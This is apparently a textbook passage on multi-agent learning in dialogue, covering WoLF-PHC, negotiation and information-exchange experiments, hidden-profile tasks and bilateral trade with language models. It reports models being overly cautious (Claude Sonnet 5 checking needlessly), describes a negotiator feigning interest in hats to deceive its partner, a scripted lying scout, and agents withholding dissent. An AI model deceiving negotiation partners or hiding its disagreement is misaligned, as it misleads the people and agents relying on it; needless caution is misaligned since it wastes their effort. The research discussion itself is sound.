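Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only for repeated games with two players and two actions each, and only for an idealised version of the algorithm that requires the player's own payoffs and the exact probabilities with which the other player acts. WoLF-PHC requires neither, but the evidence that it converges is experimental, and convergence can depend on its two step sizes. In a three-player version of matching pennies, it converged when the large step was three times the small one but not when it was twice as large.

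A more general guarantee seems unlikely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no single algorithm can, in every game, both learn the best response to a fixed partner and converge when its partner is also learning. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that rules out a large class of methods, those that are deterministic and memoryless and in which each agent knows only its own payoffs. Adding memory and randomness can avoid this limit in some cases, but no known method works for stochastic games in general.

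### Dividing apples and oranges

In the experiment by Georgila and colleagues, two agents divide equal numbers of apples and oranges. Agent 1 cares more about apples and Agent 2 more about oranges, and neither knows what the fruit is worth to the other. The first two rows of the table give the points for each fruit, and the rest show what some possible deals are worth when there are four of each.

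| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | 300 | 200 |
| One orange | 200 | 300 |
| Agent 1 takes the apples, Agent 2 the oranges | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Each takes two apples and two oranges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent 1 takes everything | 2,000 | 0 |

The total is highest when each agent gets its favourite fruit, and both do better than with an even split. Their interests still partly conflict, since either would gain from one more piece of fruit.

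The agents have two dialogue acts. An agent can make an offer, specifying how many apples and oranges the partner would get, or accept, which ends the conversation. In a sample conversation, Agent 1 offers two of each. Agent 2 replies by offering three apples, Agent 1 offers three oranges, Agent 2 offers four apples, and Agent 1 accepts. An agent loses 10 points for each act it makes, so with four of each fruit this conversation would earn 1,170 points for Agent 1 and 1,180 for Agent 2. The best possible result is 1,190 each, which requires one agent to propose the right deal immediately and the other to accept it. If they reach no agreement, the conversation stops after 20 offers from each side.

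An agent's state consists of the current offer, how many times its partner has already rejected that offer (up to four), and whether anyone has accepted it. With four of each fruit, there are 250 states and 26 actions, so the table has 6,500 entries. The furniture agents had only 160 entries because their state recorded that a proposal was pending but not what it was.

Each pair trained for five epochs, or blocks of conversations. The agents chose at random 95% of the time in the first epoch, then 80%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the next four. Georgila and colleagues varied the length of an epoch from 25,000 to 400,000 conversations, and tested each pair on one further epoch of the same length. They ran the whole experiment 20 times with four kinds of learner: Q-learning, PHC with a step of 0.2, PHC with a step of 0.05, and WoLF-PHC, which used a step of 0.05 when winning and 0.2 when losing.

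The results are average distances from the reward for the best joint deal, which is 1,200 points each for four of each fruit, 1,500 for five, and so on. The best possible distance is 10 because every agent has to perform at least one act. The middle columns give the distances after training with 100,000 conversations per epoch, and the last column gives roughly how long an epoch had to be for the policies to converge.

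| Fruit of each kind | Table entries | Q-learning | PHC, 0.2 | PHC, 0.05 | WoLF-PHC | Conversations per epoch needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 or fewer |
| 2 | 900 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 or fewer |
| 3 | 2,720 | 11.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 or fewer |
| 4 | 6,500 | 15 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 13,320 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 225,000 |
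| 6 | 24,500 | 60.8 | 33.4 | 46.1 | 33.9 | 350,000 |
| 7 | 41,600 | 95 | 56 | 187.8 | 88.6 | more than 400,000 |

All the learners did about equally well on the smallest problems. With four or more of each fruit, Q-learning generally fell behind, and Georgila and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for concurrent learning. With seven of each, however, PHC with the small step had the worst score. They say this is because it needed more than 400,000 conversations per epoch and was still acting partly at random after 100,000.

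The differences are smaller than "failed to converge" suggests. With four of each fruit, an even split would be 210 points from the target, and Q-learning was 15 points away. The distance counts points above the target as well as points below it. If one agent got one more orange than in the best deal, it would be 190 points above the target and its partner 310 below, an average distance of 250. One such run out of 20 would raise the overall average by 12 points. With five of each fruit, then, one such run could account for WoLF-PHC's 22.9, and three could account for Q-learning's 45.4. Longer conversations could have the same effect, and the averages don't distinguish between the two causes. Either way, the Q-learning agents were usually close to the best deal.

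The amount of practice required is more discouraging. Learning to divide eight pieces of fruit took 625,000 conversations in all, at 125,000 per epoch, and learning to divide twelve took 1.75 million. With seven pieces of each kind, none of the learners converged at any training length that Georgila and colleagues tried, so when they say that PHC and WoLF-PHC "always converge", they are assuming that more training would have been enough.

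In another experiment, exploration stayed at 30% in every epoch instead of falling from one epoch to the next. With four of each fruit, the agents had not converged after 225,000 conversations per epoch, although 125,000 had been enough when exploration fell. With five of each, they had not converged after 400,000, although 225,000 had been enough when exploration fell.

A constant exploration rate of 30% could cause problems both early and late in training. At first it is low for agents that have thousands of table entries to fill. By the end it makes the partner unreliable. Only one of the 26 actions is accept, so a partner that acts at random 30% of the time will fail to accept even a perfect offer in about 29% of cases. The experiment doesn't show which problem mattered more. Georgila and colleagues also tested only one rate, so their result doesn't show that constant exploration always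 fails. Bowling kept exploration at 5% throughout, and WoLF-PHC still approached equilibrium in most of his games.

### Was the variable step worth having?

Georgila and colleagues found no significant difference between WoLF-PHC and plain PHC with either fixed step. This surprised them because WoLF-PHC had done so well in earlier tests.

Bowling's thesis suggests a reason. In a game where two agents cross a grid and can both reach their goals if they don't collide, PHC converged just as WoLF-PHC did. Bowling concludes that PHC has trouble mainly in competitive or nearly competitive games. The fruit agents have different preferences, so they can find a deal that suits both and have much less reason to keep changing their policies in response to each other. Since PHC with an unlimited step is Q-learning, the most likely explanation for the results is that changing policies gradually helped,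 and that adjusting the speed of change added little in this task.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from the partner learning at the same time. Georgila and colleagues didn't train the same agents with a fixed partner for comparison, and larger tables take longer to fill whether or not the partner is learning. Bargaining can be hard to learn even without a second learner. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Party Trading Dialog*, Hiraoka, Georgila and colleagues (2015) trained one agent with simulated traders and described learning an effective policy as "a very hard problem", even in simple tasks.

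The fruit agents had at most 640 states, but a table that lists every possible offer grows very fast. With seven of each fruit, adding a third kind would take it from 41,600 entries to about 2.6 million. The tests also paired each agent only with the partner it had trained with, so it is unclear whether the agent had learned to negotiate or only to adapt to that partner. No people took part in the tests. Georgila and colleagues named human tests as their next step, and were particularly interested in users whose behaviour changes during the conversation, since learning with a changing partner ought to help most with these users.

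*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* (Xiao and Georgila, 2018) later dealt with some of these problems and got good results from plain Q-learning. The agents again negotiated over furnishing a room, with preferences that changed randomly from one dialogue to the next. The learning state was a short summary that recorded, for instance, whether a proposal was pending and whether the agent had more preferences to reveal. Hand-written rules filled in the details. Exploration again started near 100% and fell to 10%.

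In Xiao and Georgila's simulation, which garbled 30% of the acts, two agents that learned together found the best furnishing in 82% of dialogues, while agents trained with a hand-written simulated user found it in 86%. Pairs with one agent of each kind found it in 84%, so the agents that had learned together did not depend on their original partners. However, the task was fully cooperative, and the agents had not yet been tested with humans. The results suggest that a compact state can matter more than an algorithm designed for changing partners, at least when the agents share a goal.

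Language models cannot use a table, and developers train them by policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters towards higher reward. Some of the same remedies still apply. When Wang and colleagues trained their car salesperson and customer, they gave the customer a tenth of the salesperson's learning rate and half as many updates. In about three rounds out of ten, they also had one of the two practise with an older saved copy of its partner. They fixed the difference in speed in advance, whereas in WoLF-PHC it depends on who is winning. Papangelis and colleagues used WoLF-PHC itself for their restaurant agents, which had to learn from a changing partner while misreading some of what it said.

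## Exchanging information through generated language

The restaurant agents share an ontology, and neither gains by misleading the other. The seeker only has to convey a few constraints and get an address or a phone number. Papangelis and colleagues made this hard by having both agents generate their own sentences while their policies were still changing.

### Four ways to train the same two agents

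The sentences originally came from the data set of the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2), which contains conversations between callers looking for a restaurant and a machine that answers them. Papangelis and colleagues trained the seeker's generator and the provider's understanding component on the callers' sentences, and the seeker's understanding component and the provider's generator on the machine's. Callers phrase things in many more ways than the machine does, so their sentences are harder to understand and to produce. On test data, the provider's understanding component scored 0.927 and the seeker's 0.983 on F1, which penalises both missed and invented items and has a maximum of 1. The provider's generator scored 0.86 and the seeker's 0.53 on BLEU, which measures how far generated word sequences overlap with recorded ones.

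Each policy chooses one act per turn with at most one argument, which gives 23 possible actions. No single action could express both a price and a cuisine, so the seeker in the Pizza Hut conversation said "cheap restaurant" first and "italian food" a turn later.

Both agents get a positive reward if the provider offers a restaurant that matches the seeker's goal and answers every request. Otherwise, they get a negative reward. Each turn also carries a small penalty. The seeker loses points for every request in its goal that it fails to make, and the provider loses points for every request it fails to answer.

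Papangelis and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four ways. Some pairs imitated the DSTC2 recordings, while others learned by holding 20,000 conversations with each other, using the WoLF-PHC rule. In both groups, some policies trained on clean dialogue acts and others on the interpretations of sentences that the agents' own components produced. Every pair then held 1,000 test conversations in sentences, including the pairs trained on clean dialogue acts. The results are averages over three rounds of training and testing.

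| Policies learned from | Messages during training | Success | Average reward | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Dialogue acts | 44.2% | 4.42 | 10.89 |
| Recordings | Sentences | 46.3% | 6.68 | 8.65 |
| A partner that was also learning | Dialogue acts | 52.6% | 7.84 | 9.81 |
| A partner that was also learning | Sentences | 66.3% | 10.93 | 9.57 |

Training on sentences added almost 14 points for the agents that learned online and only 2 for those that imitated recordings, probably because the recordings contain few examples of what to do after these components make a mistake. Papangelis and colleagues point out that one error in understanding can change the database search and put the agent in a state that never occurs in the recordings. An agent that learns online keeps reaching such states and can learn which actions lead out of them.

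The DSTC2 recordings were also confusing examples for the imitators, because the new agents could perform only one act per turn. In the recordings, the machine answers a request for a phone number with two acts at once, an offer that names the restaurant and an inform that gives the number. An imitator that could perform several acts at once did poorly too, because it had more to learn from the same data.

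### From 95% to 53%

The agents that Papangelis and colleagues trained together on dialogue acts succeeded in 95% of conversations when they exchanged acts with a simulated seeker that followed an agenda, compared with 52.6% when they talked to each other in sentences.

Both the partner and the use of language changed between these tests. The simulated seeker follows sensible rules, while a learned seeker may name a type of food when the provider asks about the area. Papangelis and colleagues note that success dropped when the learned agents interacted with each other even without sentences, so language does not account for all of the 42 points.

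The other change was that every act now had to pass through the sender's generator and the receiver's understanding component. Small error rates add up quickly over a conversation. If 95% of messages arrive intact and a conversation needs ten of them, the chance that all ten do is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

An error need not ruin the conversation if the agents can recover, for example by asking again, but agents trained on dialogue acts have never had to do this. In training, whenever the provider chose to give a phone number, a phone number appeared in the seeker's state, so the seeker has never asked for a phone number and received a postcode.

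### How one conversation failed

The conversation with the half-read phone number contains errors of policy, generation and understanding, some easier to recover from than others. The seeker's goal is to find a cheap restaurant in the north, with no type of food specified. When its policy selects a type of food to mention instead of the area, the provider still lacks the area and may now search for a cuisine that isn't part of the goal.

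When the provider's generator later produces a postcode instead of the phone number, the seeker reads the sentence correctly and records a postcode. Its phone slot is still empty, so a good policy could ask for the number again.

Recovery is harder once the seeker's understanding component has kept only the area code and lost the last six digits of a phone number, because the phone slot is full and the seeker has no reason to ask again. The provider sees only the seeker's next sentence, so it cannot tell from a polite goodbye whether the seeker recorded the whole number. The component that made this error had a slot F1 of 0.995 on the DSTC2 test data.

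Errors of this kind also spread between language-model agents. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. In a subset of the runs, the median was five steps for an invented fact and 8.5 for a misread observation, though the second figure comes from only ten cases.

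Some agents pass errors on more readily than others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to faulty input and used this to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of multi-agent system. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the system's structure. This suggests developers can find weak points by testing agents one at a time, as Papangelis and colleagues did when they traced the phone number from component to component.

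### Rewarding each agent for its own part

Each restaurant agent sees only part of what happened, so the two can disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. Suppose the seeker's goal includes a low price but it doesn't mention this, and the provider finds a restaurant that matches everything else. The provider has done all that the seeker asked, but the seeker's goal hasn't been met. If the seeker instead states its whole goal and the provider ignores half of it, only the seeker has done its part.

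Papangelis and colleagues tried rewarding each agent for success from its own perspective. The agents did worse at the actual task because they stopped helping each other. Providers asked few questions, and seekers didn't repeat their constraints after a wrong offer.

Both habits make sense under these rewards. Every constraint the provider elicits is another it can fail to satisfy, so asking questions can only hurt its score. The seeker has already stated its constraints once, and repeating them uses up a turn. Recovering from a misunderstanding usually takes extra work from an agent that didn't cause it, and that agent has no incentive to do the work unless it shares in the result. Papangelis and colleagues don't report figures for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the agents lost.

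### How much did the second learner contribute?

None of the four training conditions paired an agent learning online with a fixed partner. The best pair's 20-point lead over the imitators could therefore come from having a partner that learns or from practising online. Papangelis and colleagues attribute the lead to treating conversation as a stochastic game, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

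Liu and Lane's experiment, also on DSTC2, separates the effect of online practice from the effect of a second learner. Their dialogue agent's success rate rose from 35.3% to 64.7%. Practicing online with a frozen simulated user added about 15 points, and letting the simulated user learn too added about 14. With a simpler training algorithm, the same two steps added about 15 and 11 points, and the second step also shortened successful conversations from 6.5 turns to 5.1.

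Liu and Lane gave both agents the same reward, based on progress. After turn $k$, a scoring program compares the user's true goal with the agent's current estimate of it, and the reward is the change in the score:

$$r_k = \mathrm{score}_k - \mathrm{score}_{k-1}$$

If the score counted correct slots, for instance, an agent that learned that the user wanted the north would earn one point, and the user would also earn one for conveying it, so neither agent could score well while leaving the other confused.

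Another concern was that the two agents might learn to exploit the game together. To guard against this, the simulated user still chose partly at random during the tests, which is also closer to how people behave, while the dialogue agent always took its best action. This didn't fully protect the results. In the runs that reached 64.7%, the simulated user's choices had become less varied, and it tended to get stuck when a conversation went badly.

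The final scores of 64.7% and 66.3% don't show which system was better. Liu and Lane gave their agents far more actions, 52 for the dialogue agent and 100 for the user, and built the sentences from templates, so a request for a phone number couldn't produce a postcode. The algorithms are also hard to compare. Papangelis and colleagues tried policy-gradient methods, with the two agents taking turns to learn, and found that these methods did worse than imitation. They attribute this to each agent's partner changing as it learns, but Liu and Lane used policy gradients and alternating updates successfully. One difference may be that Liu and Lane's policies started from imitation rather than from scratch.

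Neither team tested its agents with people, and in both systems about a third of the simulated conversations still failed.

### What fluency leaves unsolved

A language model of 2026 would rarely turn a phone number into a postcode, but exchanging information takes more than producing and reading sentences correctly. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguish three other requirements: the kind of message must be able to carry the necessary facts, the sender must choose the right ones, and the receiver must use them properly.

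Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both will report 50% whatever they have seen, so they learn nothing from each other. If they exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the order matches. In a version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

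Choosing what to send is easier for an agent that knows what its partner needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and another had the manual, and messages were limited to 64 tokens (word fragments). When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair got 74 of 100 cases right. When the other agent sent the code first, they got all 100 right. For manuals of up to 64 entries, sending the code first no longer helped once the entries were written more compactly. A compact manual of 1,024 entries still fitted into a longer message, but the receiver got only 22 of 25 cases right until it had more room to reason.

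The models in these tests were fairly small, and one of them left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges. Still, exchanging information is easier when an agent has an error code, which indicates that it needs a manual, than when nothing indicates that a fact is missing.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and people can find the right one only by pooling what each of them knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts 65 such tasks for language models. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide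 on its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice because people can also reach it by road, but no agent can work that out alone.

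After a discussion, 15 leading models of 2025 chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On three of the tasks, groups of people also did worse after a discussion, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

Better models have improved on this, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports 400 discussions for each model, in which groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time when the agents were copies of Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents each flipped a coin, at least three would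 pick the better option 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well after discussion as they would have by guessing.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to mention the facts or fail to use them by forcing every agent to reveal everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Only asking agents to share everything helped much less, with GPT-4.1 reaching 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. A better method was to require each agent, before the vote, to state one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% on the 18 tasks.

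Receivers can also contribute to the failure. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, scripted discussions in which agents stated every fact, then gave a deciding model notes listing which agents held each fact. The model gave extra weight to facts listed with many names, although those agents had only received the same fact. Removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points on tasks where the shared facts were misleading.

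Agents may also keep quiet because they disagree with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents stated in a discussion with what they answered in a separate, private query. According to their model, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents hide their disagreement less often than

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

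Here $a$ is how often an agent that goes along with the majority in public also adopts the majority's answer in private, and $\gamma$ is how much more often agents correct themselves than go wrong when they meet disagreement. If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. Agents hid disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering also hid disagreement less, but they adopted the majority's answer more often, which lowered the limit. They gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off.

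### A scout that lies

All the agents in a hidden-profile task are honest, but another of Anthropic's experiments includes a dishonest one. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. The listener relies on four scouts, each of which reports part of the situation, such as the speed of a certain route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

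Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averages all reports and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the routing accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. In general, newer models came closer to the accuracy of a listener that knows who is lying.

The scouts followed a script, so this tests in-context adaptation to partners whose behavior doesn't change. A liar that learned which lies the listener believed would probably be harder to catch.

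### Why more trust helps one group and harms the other

In both experiments an agent may have to decide what to do about a single report that conflicts with everything else it has heard. Imagine that an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge is about to flood, and one partner reports that it is. If the agent assumes that its partners' reports are right 95% of the time, the chance of a flood becomes

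$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.83$$

and it should avoid the bridge. If it assumes that they are right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.27, and it may as well cross. The trusting agent does well in the evacuation task, where the partner with the unusual fact is honest, but a lying scout can send it the wrong way. The suspicious agent resists the liar and ignores the honest witness. Anthropic concludes that adjusting a single dial between trust and suspicion would fix one problem by making the other worse.

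That argument is convincing, but trust is only part of the hidden-profile problem. Trust doesn't help if the agent that knows about the dam never mentions it, and the forced-disclosure results suggest that this was the larger problem for the models of 2025. Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, so models don't have to sacrifice one for the other.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, show how often one agent's message leads another to make a mistake in ordinary work. They gave one agent the evidence for a question and a message containing another agent's answer. Of 2,667 questions that the receiver could answer correctly alone, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the message. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers checked, the receiver gave the sender's wrong answer rather than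 a different wrong answer. Neither labelling the message as unverified nor telling the receiver to put the evidence first made a clear difference. But when the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

An agent therefore needs some way to tell which messages to believe. The sender's past record can help, but models don't necessarily use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions with help from two peers, one always right and one always wrong. When the peers swapped roles in the test, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.7%.

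In their remedy, the model writes a profile of each peer's reliability before it sees the new question or answers. This change alone raised one untrained model's score on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. But the method depends on peers staying as reliable as they were, so a peer that built up a good record and then began to lie would benefit from it.

People rely partly on institutions to decide how far to trust what others say. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. It also points out that when agents meet, they usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

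Some models can adjust their trust well when they know how their partner behaves. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios that stated the rules for the partner's performance and the costs of checking its work, helping it or taking over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages of a scenario 96.9% of the time, while the others ranged from 56.5% to 81.5%. Many of their mistakes came from being too cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the cost of checking outweighed the benefit. The listener in the scout experiment had no such rules and had to work out from the contradictions that there was something to check.

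## Negotiating with a partner whose interests differ

The lying scout in Anthropic's experiment followed a script and gained nothing from its lies, but a negotiator can gain a lot by lying. In a negotiation, agents talk to reach a deal that they both want, but their rewards are partly opposed, so they prefer different deals. The agents that divided apples and oranges were negotiating in this sense, although they could only make and accept offers. Agents that bargain in sentences can also give reasons, apply pressure and misrepresent what they want.

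### One book, two hats and three balls

Suppose agents A and B must divide a book, two hats and three balls. Each has access only to its own values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

| | Value of each to A | Value of each to B |
|---|---|---|
| Book (1) | 4 | 1 |
| Hats (2) | 3 | 0 |
| Balls (3) | 0 | 3 |

The whole collection is worth 10 points to either agent. If A takes the book and both hats and B takes the balls, A scores 10 and B scores 9. This deal is Pareto optimal, which means no other deal would give one agent more without giving the other less. If B kept one hat, A would score 7 and B would still score 9. That deal is not Pareto optimal, because B could give A the hat without losing any points.

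B can still do better at A's expense. It opens by asking for the hats and the balls, which would leave A with only the book, worth 4 points. A objects that it needs the hats. B then pretends to concede them and asks for the book in return. This looks like a fair exchange to A, which values the hats at 6 points and doesn't know that B has no use for them. B ends up with the book and the balls, for 10 points. This deal is Pareto optimal too, so checking for Pareto optimality would not reveal the deception.

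By feigning interest in the hats, B risks nine points to gain one. If honesty would have secured those nine points, feigning interest raises B's expected score only if it makes the talks break down less than one time in ten.

### Imitating people, then bargaining harder

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls under these rules. They agreed on a division 80% of the time and scored an average of 6.0 out of 10.

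A neural network then learned to imitate them. It processed each dialogue twice, once from each side with that side's values, and learned to predict every word and the final division without needing slots or dialogue acts. The agent wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making it bargain harder.

One method was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with a second copy of the imitation model and its score made the words it had used more or less likely in future. Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, but only one copy learned. They kept the other fixed because the agents drifted away from human language when both learned. To keep the learner's language close to human language, they followed every four reinforcement updates with an update on the human dialogues.

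The other method, dialogue rollouts, needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, playing both sides, and it sends the message with the best average score. This corrects imitation's bias toward accepting offers. There are far fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counter-offer, so accepting is often the most likely single reply even when a counter-offer would score higher.

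Lewis and colleagues tested the agents in negotiations with the imitation model and with people, using new sets of items and values. The agent's score comes first in each pair.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals with people | Score in completed deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
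| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent beat the imitation model 7.1 to 4.2, having only drawn with it before. Against people, it lost 4.3 to 5.0 and scored less than the imitation model it started from, which scored 4.7. When people made a deal with the agent, it earned only slightly more than the imitation model (6.4 points against 6.2), and they made deals with it less often.

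The agent had mostly learned that its training partner, the imitation model, gives in. Lewis and colleagues report that agents trained or planning to maximize their score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, many of whom preferred to leave with nothing. They were probably not objecting to a machine, since the researchers had told them that their partner was human and few seemed to suspect otherwise.

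With human partners, every method of pursuing the score improved the agent's margin over its partner, which supports Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that pursuing the score beats imitation with people as well. But an agent's reward in this task is its own points, and only rollouts without reinforcement learning increased those. The toughest agent, which combined rollouts with reinforcement learning, outscored its human partners but earned slightly fewer points than the imitation model did.

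### Separating strategy from wording

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies reinforcement learning only to an agent's strategy, not its wording. The negotiator has a parser, a manager and a generator. The parser uses keyword rules to turn "How about 150?" into the act propose(price=150). The manager picks the next act based on the sequence of acts so far. The generator then retrieves a sentence that a person used for such an act in a similar context and fills in the new price.

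This resembles the restaurant agents, but the acts are deliberately coarse. If a buyer asks whether a television has scratches, the manager chooses only "inform", and the generator must use the question to find a suitable answer. With fewer than about ten kinds of act, the manager has little to learn, and reinforcement learning can't damage the grammar.

He and colleagues collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist. An agent's reward was 1 for its own target price, 0 for a price halfway between the two targets, and −1 for the partner's target or no deal. During training, its partner was again a fixed model that imitated people. The last column below gives the average reward in tests with people, counting each failed negotiation as −1.

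| Negotiator | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Deals | Reward in completed deals | Reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Imitation, acts, with hand-written pricing | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

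Separating the choice of dialogue act from its wording kept the language coherent, whereas the agent trained on words used just three sentences for 81.6% of its messages. But both agents learned to name their target price and refuse to change it. They got that price whenever they reached a deal, but they seldom reached one, and the agent trained on acts did much worse overall than before reinforcement learning. The same happened in negotiations over books, hats and balls, where its score with people fell from 5.2 to 3.3.

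He and colleagues give the same reason as Lewis and colleagues: the simulated partner usually agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people got annoyed. The best results came from hand-written rules that split the difference between the two latest offers. The designers supplied the knowledge that people expect some give and take, because the agent could not learn it from its training partner.

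### Self-play with a language model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the books, hats and balls game again, this time with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. They used full self-play, in which both players were copies of the same model, so the partner learned too. The two copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the dialogues in which a player had scored above average. They repeated this ten times.

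Training raised the model's average score from 0.4 to 5.8 against a copy of itself. The gain carried over to games with people, where the average rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Most of this gain came from learning to reach a valid deal. Only 13.3% of games with people ended in one before training, because the model invented items or submitted impossible divisions, but 76.5% did afterward. Dividing the scores by these rates gives around 6 points per completed deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues also found that further rounds of training brought no improvement among completed deals with people. Only 49% of the trained model's games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

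Training on 300 human games from the collection by Lewis and colleagues, without self-play, gave almost the same score with people (4.8 points). Two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7.

Liao and colleagues could also change how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items are worth $X$ to it and its partner's items are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

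With $\lambda = 0$, each player cares only about its own items, as in the original game. With $\lambda = 1$, the game is fully cooperative, and scores with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19. With $\lambda = -1$, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Copies of the model learned to reach deals with each other in this version, but the model did not improve against GPT-4 and often failed to reach agreement with people.

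### Prices and private limits

Some negotiations ought to fail. In bilateral trade with private information, a seller has a lowest acceptable price $s$, a buyer has a highest acceptable price $b$, and neither knows the other's limit. If $b$ is higher than $s$, any price $p$ between them benefits both, and they divide a surplus of $b-s$:

$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b-p}{b-s}, \qquad \text{seller's share} = \frac{p-s}{b-s}$$

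If the seller's limit is $60, the buyer's is $100 and they settle on $90, the seller gets three quarters of the $40 surplus. If the buyer's limit is only $50, the right outcome is no deal. But a buyer who can't pay more sounds just like one who is pretending. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade when both sides act in their own interest, may walk away and receive no subsidy.

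In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 such negotiations between five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. The models did not learn during the tournament. They wrote messages in free text but used separate commands to make and accept offers, so it was always clear whether a price was binding.

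OpenAI's o3 did best as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered its price quickly. It took 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the worthwhile deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got only 24.3% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues argue that opening high and then conceding lets a seller find out what each buyer will pay.

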